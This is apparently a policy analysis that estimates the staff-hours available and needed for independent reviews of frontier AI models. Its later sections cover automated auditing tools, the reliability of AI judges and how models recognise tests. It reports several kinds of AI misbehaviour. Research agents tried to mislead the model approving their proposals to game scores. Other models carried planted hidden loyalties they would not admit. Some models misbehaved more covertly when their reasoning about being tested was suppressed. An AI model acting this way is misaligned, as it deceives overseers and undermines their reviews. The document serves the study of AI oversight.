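This forecast hasn't been rigorously tested. Its 90% ranges contain all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but Kumar and Manning fitted their method to data that included those years. The actual numbers of models within a factor of ten of the largest were 7, 19, 16 and 11, an average of 13 a year, so a forecast of 15 is at least consistent with past counts.

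By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had counted 30 models above 10^25 operations. A straight line between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives about 29 for that date. But six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months, a rate of 36 a year, while the forecast increase for 2025 was 22. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* reports a much larger Epoch count, at least 201 models and possibly 126 more. That count uses the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and most of the models in it are probably far from the frontier. Neither count tests the forecast for 2026.

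The forecast's count also differs slightly from the one reviewers need. It leaves out models that companies never release and changes that other companies make to released models. It may include image and video generators, and models available only in China. It also uses training compute as a proxy for ability, so it would miss a smaller model that performs as well as the largest ones.

### The annual count

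The forecast covers new models, but counts for the other classes depend on the number of developers and the number of releases per developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The estimate uses eight as its central figure, with a range of 5 to 15 from the chairs of the Code.

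Release rates are harder to establish. The reviews and cases already described involve at least seven models from two companies over roughly the past year:

| Developer | Models | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Astra (internal only) | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 | 3 |

These are minimums because the list of releases is incomplete. Outsiders also often cannot tell how a company made each model, and the names don't show it. GPT-5.6 could be GPT-5.5 with further training or the product of a new pre-training run.

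METR's measurements offer a broader check. METR added 17 models to its results between March 2025 and January 2026, a rate of about 20 a year. Some of these may have been older models, but METR doesn't measure everything, so the true number of new models and upgrades is probably higher.

Internal models are the least visible. In early 2026, four developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, so companies were using at least four such models at about the same time. If a typical developer puts two new models into internal use each year, eight developers would put 16 into use.

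The count follows these rules:

- A developer counts if its best model is at the frontier under the one-year definition.
- A new model comes from a new large pre-training run. An upgrade is a more capable variant made from an existing model. A smaller version is a cheaper variant that is no more capable than one already reviewed.
- A model with different safeguards or substantially different tools counts as a variant. A new price, name or speed setting does not.
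- An internal deployment counts separately if the company never releases the model, or if its staff use it for real work for at least a month before release.
- Checkpoints do not count until someone uses them for real work.
- A customer's fine-tune counts only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The one-month cut-off is arbitrary. A shorter period would add nearly every released model to the internal count, since employees normally try a model before customers do.

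| Class | Basis | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models | Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2026 | 6 | 15 | 29 |
| Upgrades | 2, 3 or 4 per developer (assumed) | 10 | 24 | 60 |
| Smaller versions | 1, 2 or 3 per developer (assumed) | 5 | 16 | 45 |
| Changed safeguards or tools | 1, 2 or 4 per developer (assumed) | 5 | 16 | 60 |
| Internal deployments | 1, 2 or 4 per developer (assumed) | 5 | 16 | 60 |
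| Customers' fine-tunes | Above the one-third threshold (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **31** | **87** | **259** |

The central figures imply about five new models and upgrades per developer each year. That is above the minimum of three or four for OpenAI and Anthropic, and may be too high for slower companies. Kumar and Manning's figure may include some upgrades, because their data consist of named models rather than pre-training runs. If so, the table counts those upgrades twice.

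As with the hours for a full review, combining all the low values and all the high values exaggerates the range. For upgrades, the number of developers varies by a factor of 3 and the rate by a factor of 2. If both are 80% intervals with lognormal shapes and unrelated errors, the combined range is:

> e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 3.7

An 80% range for upgrades would therefore be about 13 to 47 instead of 10 to 60. The top of the range would be 3.7 times the bottom instead of 6 times. The totals in the last row exaggerate the spread even more.

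Company reviews are an alternative way to organise part of this work, so adding them to the table would count the governance and security checks twice. There would be 5 company reviews a year if five developers each had one, 16 if eight developers each had two, and 30 if 15 developers each had two.

The central count is 15 new models, 56 variants and 16 internal deployments. If only new models get a full review, reviewers must do 15 a year, and if upgrades get one too, they must do 39. The Code is closer to the second approach, because an upgrade that is clearly more capable cannot count as similarly safe. But it lets developers reuse the parts of the previous assessment that are still valid, so most upgrades should need more than a short check and less than a full review.

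## How many qualified reviewer-hours exist, and whether they are enough

The central count includes 87 models, variants and internal deployments. Whether reviewers can cover them all depends on how many people have the necessary skills, how much of their time they spend on reviews, and whether developers give them access.

### Who is qualified

A qualified reviewer has a skill the review needs, is independent of the developer, and can get access to the model and the relevant records. Some work also requires a security clearance. If someone doesn't meet one of these conditions for a review, their hours don't count toward it, though they may count toward another.

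A full review needs several skills that few people combine. Machine-learning engineers build the tools that bring out a model's abilities. Biologists and chemists judge whether its answers would actually help someone make a weapon, and security specialists attack its safeguards. People with audit experience check the company's records against what it says it does. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, told Irwin (2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*) that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about a company's internal governance.

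Security clearances matter most when reviewers test a model for weapons risks, because a biologist without one can test it against published science but not against secret findings. CAISI, which the US government recently renamed CAISSI, leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It can also call on a taskforce, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. The UK AI Security Institute recruits some of its staff from British intelligence agencies.

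Requiring independence is difficult because AI developers have trained many of the best reviewers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) says that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reports criticism of its closeness to the industry. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' employees, but uses large amounts of free computing on their models. A rule against all former employees would exclude some of the most capable people. A rule against owning shares is easier to defend, but it can cost the reviewer a lot of money. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, sold his Anthropic stake after joining. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, puts the company's value at about $4 billion in early 2023 and says it could soon reach $900 billion, a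 225-fold rise, although new share issues would have diluted an early stake.

AB 1405, California's auditor registry law, could make qualified people easier to count, but it would not create more of them. A long list could also overstate how many people can review frontier models, because someone who is good at checking recruitment software for bias may not know how to test a model for hacking skills.

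### How many people there are

The table counts only technical staff. The UK institute and METR publish enough information for a count. The CAISI figure is an inference, and the other five rows are assumptions.

| Organisation | Low | Central | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100 | 100 | 120 | Its own page: "100+ technical staff" |
| METR | 27 | 27 | 30 | Technical staff named on its own page, November 2026 |
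| CAISI | 15 | 25 | 40 | Inferred from its budget and the UK institute's size |
| Apollo Research | 10 | 20 | 30 | Assumed |
| Transluce | 5 | 10 | 20 | Assumed |
| SecureBio, AI work only | 5 | 10 | 20 | Assumed |
| EU AI Office, model safety only | 10 | 30 | 60 | Assumed |
| Private evaluators (XBOW, Faculty, Pattern Labs and others) | 20 | 50 | 100 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **192** | **272** | **420** | |

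The Star reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees in total, but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The table uses the institute's figure.

For CAISI there are two ways to get a number. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. If the UK total is between 100 and 140, CAISI had fewer than 33 to 47 people. The other way uses a cost model from IFP, an American think tank, which allows $350,000 per employee, 10% on top for overheads, and then another 18% for contractors and computing. With CAISI's funding of about $15 million:

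> $15 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ÷ $350,000 ≈ 33 people

A temporary loan provides $5 million of that $15 million. Without the loan, the same calculation gives 22 people. CAISI has also lost staff since the summer, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so 25 technical staff may be an overestimate.

The five assumed rows contribute 120 of the 272 people. If each were half as large, the total would drop to 212. The count also includes some overlap, because METR advises the EU AI Office under contract, and an hour a METR employee spends on that work is not available for a review of Anthropic.

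### From people to hours

If organisations have 100 staff, of whom 70% are technical and spend 40% of their time on reviews, they supply:

> 100 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 1,800 = 50,400 hours a year

Changing the two shares gives these totals for the same 100 staff:

| Technical share | 20% of time on reviews | 40% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| 70% | 25,200 | 50,400 | 75,600 |
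| 90% | 32,400 | 64,800 | 97,200 |

A technical share of 70% looks about right for METR. It names 27 technical and six operations staff, and also has leaders and policy staff. If there are six leaders and policy staff in total, the technical share is 27 ÷ 39, or 69%. IFP found six to ten technical employees for each support employee at organisations such as METR and the UK institute. That implies a technical share of 86% to 91%, but IFP's budget lists policy teams separately. The staff table already excludes non-technical staff, so only the time share matters from here on.

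The 40% share fits METR's current work. Its 27 technical staff work 48,600 hours a year, and 40% of that is 19,440. If the six METR employees at Anthropic are all technical and stay for a year, they use 10,800. The remaining 8,640 would cover two assessments of four developers, at 3,300 hours per assessment, and six or seven reviews of 300 hours, which is roughly METR's recent output. METR's *Updates* lists two reviews of sections of an Anthropic report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring in less than three weeks of October and November 2026. This work would leave none of the 19,440 hours for METR's new pilot at OpenAI.

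The same share looks too high for the UK institute. It would mean that the institute's 100 technical staff supply 72,000 hours a year, or 6,000 hours per model if they test a dozen models a year (a guess). But the institute had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only seven days before launch, and it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. Thirty people working full-time for a week supply 1,050 hours. Preparation and later testing add to this, but the institute also does research on alignment, human influence and the resilience of society, advises ministers and awards grants. A share of 20% seems more realistic.

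The whole field has 272 technical staff. If they spend 40% of their time on review, they supply about 196,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 109 full-time reviewers. At 20%, they supply about 98,000 hours, the equivalent of 54.

Reviewers spend the rest of their time building tests. The calculation below leaves test-building out of both the hours a review needs and the share of time reviewers spend on reviews, because counting it in only one would be inconsistent. IFP expects government tests to run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. This seems optimistic, because METR's task collection was nearly saturated within a year.

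### Why the supply grows slowly

METR's chief executive was already saying in the summer that she lacked candidates rather than money. Since then, Business Standard reports, METR has secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job advertisement, offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. Taking the middle of that range, and borrowing IFP's multiplier of 1.8 for costs beyond salary:

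> $395,000 × 1.8 ≈ $710,000 per person per year
>
> $71 million ÷ $710,000 = 100 person-years

The commitments could pay METR's 27 technical staff for almost four years, or nearly four times as many people for one year. METR says that from March to June 2026 it recruited from leading PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors.

Governments pay less than AI companies. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the UK institute earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. IFP assumes almost the same salary for CAISI and expects senior researchers to need more than the normal federal pay scale allows. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, which suggests they are motivated by more than pay, but there are few such people to recruit, and they may not stay long.

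Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. If a tour lasts two years, an office of 100 must hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. Two CAISI directors have left much sooner than that. The administration dismissed one within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned a few months later.

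New reviewers also need training, which takes up experienced reviewers' time. Suppose METR hires ten people, and assume that in their first year each works at half speed and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The net gain that year would be equivalent to three experienced reviewers.

> 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3 full-time reviewers gained in the first year

If the ten came from Apollo or the UK institute instead, they might need less training, but the field would have no more people than before. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that continuous auditing is very demanding, though she does not consider the staffing problem insurmountable.

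More public money would probably help CAISI more than it would help METR. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, which would pay for about 185 people under the cost model above. If 100 of the additional staff were technical and spent 40% of their time on reviews, they would add 72,000 hours a year. A bill now in Congress would provide $20 million, enough for about 44 people. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind it, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

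### Hours needed against hours available

The number of items in each class comes from the annual count. A full review of a new model takes 5,000 to 12,000 hours. The central case uses 8,500, the lower end of the task-by-task estimate. The lower range for upgrades, 1,500 to 6,000 hours, is an assumption.

The estimates for the remaining classes are based on narrow reviews of 100 to 500 hours each, with 300 as the central figure. A smaller version or a change of safeguards gets one review. An internal deployment gets three, because its behaviour, safeguards and setting all need checking.

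| Class | Number (low / central / high) | Hours each | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New models | 6 / 15 / 29 | 5,000 / 8,500 / 12,000 | 30,000 / 127,500 / 348,000 |
| Upgrades | 10 / 24 / 60 | 1,500 / 3,000 / 6,000 | 15,000 / 72,000 / 360,000 |
| Smaller versions | 5 / 16 / 45 | 100 / 300 / 500 | 500 / 4,800 / 22,500 |
| Changed safeguards or tools | 5 / 16 / 60 | 100 / 300 / 500 | 500 / 4,800 / 30,000 |
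| Internal deployments | 5 / 16 / 60 | 300 / 900 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 14,400 / 90,000 |
| Customers' fine-tunes | 0 / 0 / 5 | 100 / 300 / 500 | 0 / 0 / 2,500 |
| **Total** | | | **47,500 / 223,500 / 853,000** |

New models and upgrades account for 89% of the hours in the central total. The other 48 items make up more than half of the count but need only 24,000 hours in total.

The low case for the coverage ratio combines the fewest staff, a 20% time share, and the highest need. The high case combines the most staff, a 60% time share, and the lowest need.

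| Case | Hours available | Hours needed | Coverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 69,120 | 853,000 | 0.08 |
| Central | 195,840 | 223,500 | 0.88 |
| High | 453,600 | 47,500 | 9.5 |

The two outer cases occur only if every input is wrong in the same direction. If we instead treat the supply and demand ranges as 80% intervals of independent lognormal distributions, the ratio lies between about 0.16 and 4.9. That range is still too wide to tell whether there is a shortage. Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help most.

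| Input | Lower value | Higher value | Ratio at lower value | Ratio at higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time on reviews | 20% | 60% | 0.44 | 1.31 |
| Technical staff | 192 | 420 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| New models per year | 6 | 29 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Upgrades per year | 10 | 60 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Hours per full review | 5,000 | 12,000 | 1.15 | 0.71 |
| Hours per upgrade | 1,500 | 6,000 | 1.04 | 0.66 |

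The share of staff time spent on review matters most, and it is also the easiest figure to find out, because each organisation could publish its own. The UK institute supplies more than a third of the technical staff, and its share is probably below 40%. The true ratio of available to required hours is therefore more likely to be between 0.4 and 0.9 than above 1. For the ambitious full review, which takes 33,000 hours, the ratio would be 0.33 even at a 40% share.

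The supply of specialists is a tighter limit than the total supply of reviewers. The leaner full review includes 900 to 1,800 hours of testing for biological and chemical weapons risks. At the midpoint of 1,350 hours, fifteen new models need 20,250 hours. A specialist who spends 40% of the year on reviews supplies 720 hours, so new models alone require about 28 specialists, and upgrades would add to that. METR says it lacks this expertise, so it can't provide any. If SecureBio has ten, the UK institute, CAISI and private firms must provide the other 18.

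### What the present supply can cover

A simpler calculation avoids most of the assumptions about variants. Suppose six developers each need four full reviews a year, and use the whole range from the 2024 expert survey, about 8,000 to 68,000 hours for each review:

> 6 × 4 × 8,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 107 full-time reviewers
>
> 6 × 4 × 68,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 907 full-time reviewers

The field has the equivalent of 54 to 109 full-time reviewers, so at best it could barely meet the lowest figure. If the same 24 reviews were narrow, taking 100 to 500 hours each, they would occupy one to seven people.

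A permanent team of six reviewers supplies 10,800 hours a year. One such team for each developer would require 36 reviewers for six developers and 48 for eight. The table compares these standards with others, using central values unless it states otherwise.

| Standard | Hours needed per year | Full-time reviewers | Ratio at 40% of time | Ratio at 20% of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One narrow review for each of the 87 items | 26,100 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
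| Six-person team at six developers | 64,800 | 36 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Three narrow reviews for each of the 87 items | 78,300 | 44 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Six-person team at eight developers | 86,400 | 48 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Full review of the 15 new models only | 127,500 | 71 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 24 full reviews at 8,000 hours | 192,000 | 107 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| Review of all 87 items, scaled to the change | 223,500 | 124 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
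| Full review of new models and upgrades | 331,500 | 184 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Ambitious full review of the 15 new models | 495,000 | 275 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 24 full reviews at 68,000 hours | 1,632,000 | 907 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Present staff could give every model, variant and internal deployment up to three narrow reviews, or they could keep a small team at each of the leading developers. They could not do both if they spend only 20% of their time on reviews. Full reviews of just the new models would require 40% of their time. Present staff could not fully review every new model and upgrade.

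A six-person team could finish only one or two of those reviews a year for a developer that releases about five new models and upgrades, so it can't replace them. Divided among eight developers, the central estimate of need, 223,500 hours, comes to about 27,900 hours each, the work of about 16 people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs reaches a similar conclusion from experience. He expects six people at Anthropic to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, and he notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He sells security services, so he has some interest in larger audits, but the estimate of 16 people per developer also implies that six are too few.

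The strictest proposed American law, the Mass Wins Act in Massachusetts, would need about as many reviewers as the lower of the two estimates for six developers. Legislators are negotiating the final text, which would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months, according to Irwin. If one evaluation covers all of a developer's current models, eight developers need 24 a year. At 8,500 hours each, that is 204,000 hours, or 113 full-time reviewers, before the compliance audits. If narrow reviews of 500 hours satisfied the law, seven full-time reviewers could do all 24. The law's feasibility therefore depends more on how legislators define an evaluation than on how often they require one.

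Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill to address the shortage by having government reviewers do some of the work while independent organisations grow. This makes sense only if the government has spare reviewers, and CAISI has perhaps 25 technical staff.

### Is access the real limit?

One could object that none of this matters much, because reviewers can only use the hours that developers allow them. A hundred idle biologists cannot test a model they have never received. For each review, the usable hours are the smaller of two quantities:

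> usable hours = minimum of (hours reviewers can supply, hours the developer's access allows)

Usable hours are the smaller of the hours reviewers have and the hours a developer allows. This minimum has to be taken separately for each developer, because unused access at one company can't be used to review another. Suppose reviewers have 10,000 hours available for each of two companies. One company would allow 15,000 hours, and the other gives six people two weeks, or 420 hours. The usable total is 10,000 + 420 = 10,420 hours. Comparing only the totals, 20,000 hours of labour and 15,420 hours of access, would wrongly give 15,420 usable hours.

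For reviews that need internal material, access is currently a tighter limit than the supply of reviewer-hours. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's pilot and Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI add up to about 15,000 hours a year. That is 8% of the field's review time at the 40% share and 15% at the 20% share. METR's and Goodfire's pilots at OpenAI would add an unknown amount. Most other reviewers work from outside the companies.

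The UK institute's access is less clear. The Star reports that the institute's researchers get no information about how companies train the leading models, but the institute says it has privileged access to developers' methods. It may know something about the methods without seeing the details of particular training runs.

A review's findings can also fail to reach the people who need them. METR spent months investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers cannot check an important part of the reasoning. In June 2026, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports. In October it planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according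 to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CAISI's reviewer-hours are still useful if they inform the government's decisions, but they do little to help a customer or an insurer judge whether a model is safe.

Access is easier to expand than staff, however. A company can grant it within weeks, as Anthropic did between September and October. If all eight developers each admitted six people on similar terms, the reviewers would need 86,400 hours a year. At the 20% share, the field has 97,920 hours, so a ninth team would use nearly all of the remaining 11,520, and pre-release testing elsewhere would have to stop. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

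If developers gave outsiders enough access to review all 87 items, the work would take 223,500 hours, more than the supply whichever time share is assumed. Labour would then limit review more than access would. Even one developer's share would occupy 16 full-time reviewers, more than half of METR's technical staff.

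## How far AI tools and narrower reviews can cut the hours

The central estimate, that reviewers need 223,500 hours a year, assumes that people do nearly all the work and that every model, variant and internal deployment gets some review. Reviewers could cut these hours by giving part of the work to AI systems or by examining less.

### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of a behavioural test. A person first writes a paragraph, called a seed instruction, that describes a situation. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an AI system in a hospital comes across a memo revealing that managers shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The system also has the means to switch off its own oversight. The rest of the test runs as follows:

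1. An *auditor* model invents the user, the files and the tools, and writes the opening messages.
2. The model under test, called the *target*, responds. The auditor plays both the user and the tools. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A *judge* model picks out the important passages in the transcript and then scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.
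4. A person sorts the transcripts by score, reads the most worrying ones and improves the seed instruction.

In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on each of 14 models with five different auditors, producing 555 transcripts per model. Transcripts are often tens of thousands of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour for a 20,000-token transcript, or 555 hours for one model.

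Petri also makes tests faster to build. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building an experiment from scratch, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They already knew what had worked the first time, so the true time saving is probably smaller.

Petri looks for problems nobody has specified in detail. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a known behaviour occurs. The reviewer describes the behaviour, and AI models analyse the description, write scenarios, run them and score the results. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to produce tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models.

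### Whether the scores can be trusted

These tools save hours only if reviewers can rely on the judge's scores without rereading everything. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means the same order. The researchers had refined the instructions partly on that model's mistakes, which probably raised its correlation. They also instructed models to show ten odd habits, and Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

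Other comparisons of AI judges with human raters are fairly encouraging. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge model agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (88.9%). In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and human raters gave the same rating (pass, borderline or fail) to 70% of 50 scenarios. The researchers had picked 30 of those scenarios because they were borderline, so agreement on an ordinary set might be higher.

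A judge that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Those figures don't establish which was wrong when the two disagreed, so a person has to check.

False alarms take up reviewers' time too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. The grader flagged a small share of transcripts as sabotage. People read some of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable explanation for doing a task imperfectly.

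Missed faults are more serious. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often they occur. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many varied texts for the investigated model to complete.

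Repeating the audit would help with some behaviours more than others. Using chat alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Still, at these rates, an automated audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours.

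### The hours that remain

Suppose AI tools speed up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. The hours that remain, as a share of the original, are:

> (1 − a) + a ÷ s

If *a* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, this gives 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%. Even an infinitely fast tool would leave 20%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work sped up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Lowest possible |
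| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 73% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 46% | 41% | 40% |
| 80% | 47% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| 95% | 37% | 15% | 6% | 5% |

Once tools are ten times faster than people, making them faster still saves little. Extending them to more tasks saves more.

Any estimate of the speed-up also has to include the time people spend checking the tool's output. If a test took four hours to build by hand and now takes 15 minutes, the speed-up is 16-fold. If somebody then spends an hour reading transcripts to check that the test measures the right thing, the speed-up drops to 3.2-fold.

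An 80% share is optimistic for a full review. In the leaner version of the task-by-task estimate, testing takes 3,600 of 8,500 hours, or 42%. To reach 80%, AI tools would have to take over all the testing and another 3,200 of the 4,900 hours for governance, documents, security and judging the evidence. A more cautious assumption is that they speed up 80% of the testing tenfold and nothing else:

> 3,600 × 0.28 + 4,900 ≈ 5,900 hours

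That saves 31% of the hours. For the longer version of the review, with 7,200 hours of testing, the total falls from 12,100 to about 6,900 hours, a saving of 43%. The real savings are probably a little larger, because AI tools can also help people read documents.

Choosing what to test is still mainly a job for people. Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations on a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones. It also warns that the auditor may fail to simulate complex software or situations that need specialist knowledge. A biologist would therefore still have to design much of a test for bioweapons risks.

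Interviews are hard to automate because employees may be less willing to admit a problem to software, particularly if the company can read the log. Reviewers also have to notice when an answer avoids the question, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of its own staff. An AI tool can still draft questions and search the answers for contradictions.

Judging the evidence takes about 1,500 hours in the worksheet, under the same lognormal assumption as before. Someone then has to sign the conclusion and defend it to the developer, a regulator or a court. If that person has not examined the main evidence, their signature would add nothing to the AI tool's output.

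### What automated research shows about review

Research on AI resembles reviewing it, because both involve choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. Two experiments in summer 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, but had very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the scores. For all ten problems, the best-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

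For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. People had also chosen and checked the tests. The experiment is therefore evidence for a high speed-up on work with a reliable score, but it provides little evidence about deciding what the score should measure.

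Agents failed at that decision in the other experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

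The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and spent less than half of their budget. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A second experiment, which used GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had much the same problems.

The agents' drafts also went to AI reviewers, whose work is closer to external review. These reviewers flagged many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but they listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the work. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter AI reviewers distinguished good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

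Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. The grading took experts days, so it could not easily have covered more papers. For now, the results suggest that AI saves reviewers a lot of time on running tests and a little on judging them.

Cutting reviewer-hours further could be dangerous. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe model. An automated review could fail in the same way, and the hours it saved would make it tempting to accept.

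### When the reviewer is another AI model

Most of the strongest models available for reviewing come from the companies under review. Souly and colleagues, who work for the British government, tested three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, and used Sonnet 4.5 to run the tests because it had done best in early trials. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 carried out the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, agents re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the model that approved their proposals. The count excludes any cheating that the monitors missed.

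The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour models from their own developer. In Anthropic's first Petri trial, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models. *Pressure Reveals Character* found negligible bias when Claude judged Claude.

A judge can be impartial and still have the same blind spots as the target. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that two Claude judges agreed with each other on 80% of 184 messages, no more often than they agreed with judges from other developers, which is somewhat reassuring. But the judges were labeling messages between teammates, which is much easier than spotting deliberate sabotage. Models from different companies could also agree because they share a fault, for instance from learning from much of the same text.

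A second AI judge helps much less if it shares the first one's faults. Two judges that each miss 10% of problems independently will together miss only 1%, but if they always miss the same problems, they will together miss 10%, the same as one judge alone. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) sensibly used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but reviewers also need to compare a sample of the judges' verdicts with human judgement.

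Anthropic has since handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep the tool independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, describes the tool as a joint project with the UK institute's Red Team. Outside development prevents an AI company from quietly weakening the tool, but reviewers still have to choose an auditor model and a judge model to run inside it.

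### Models that recognise a test

Automated tests are cheap enough to run by the thousand, but they are of little use if the model recognises them all. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) supports METR's observation that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. Recognition also changes the results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less.

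Simulated users can be easy to spot. Anthropic found the word "curious" 233 times as often in Petri's messages as in real conversations. *Petri 2.0* added a filter for implausible messages, and people rewrote the seed instructions. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Models may also recognise a test without saying so.

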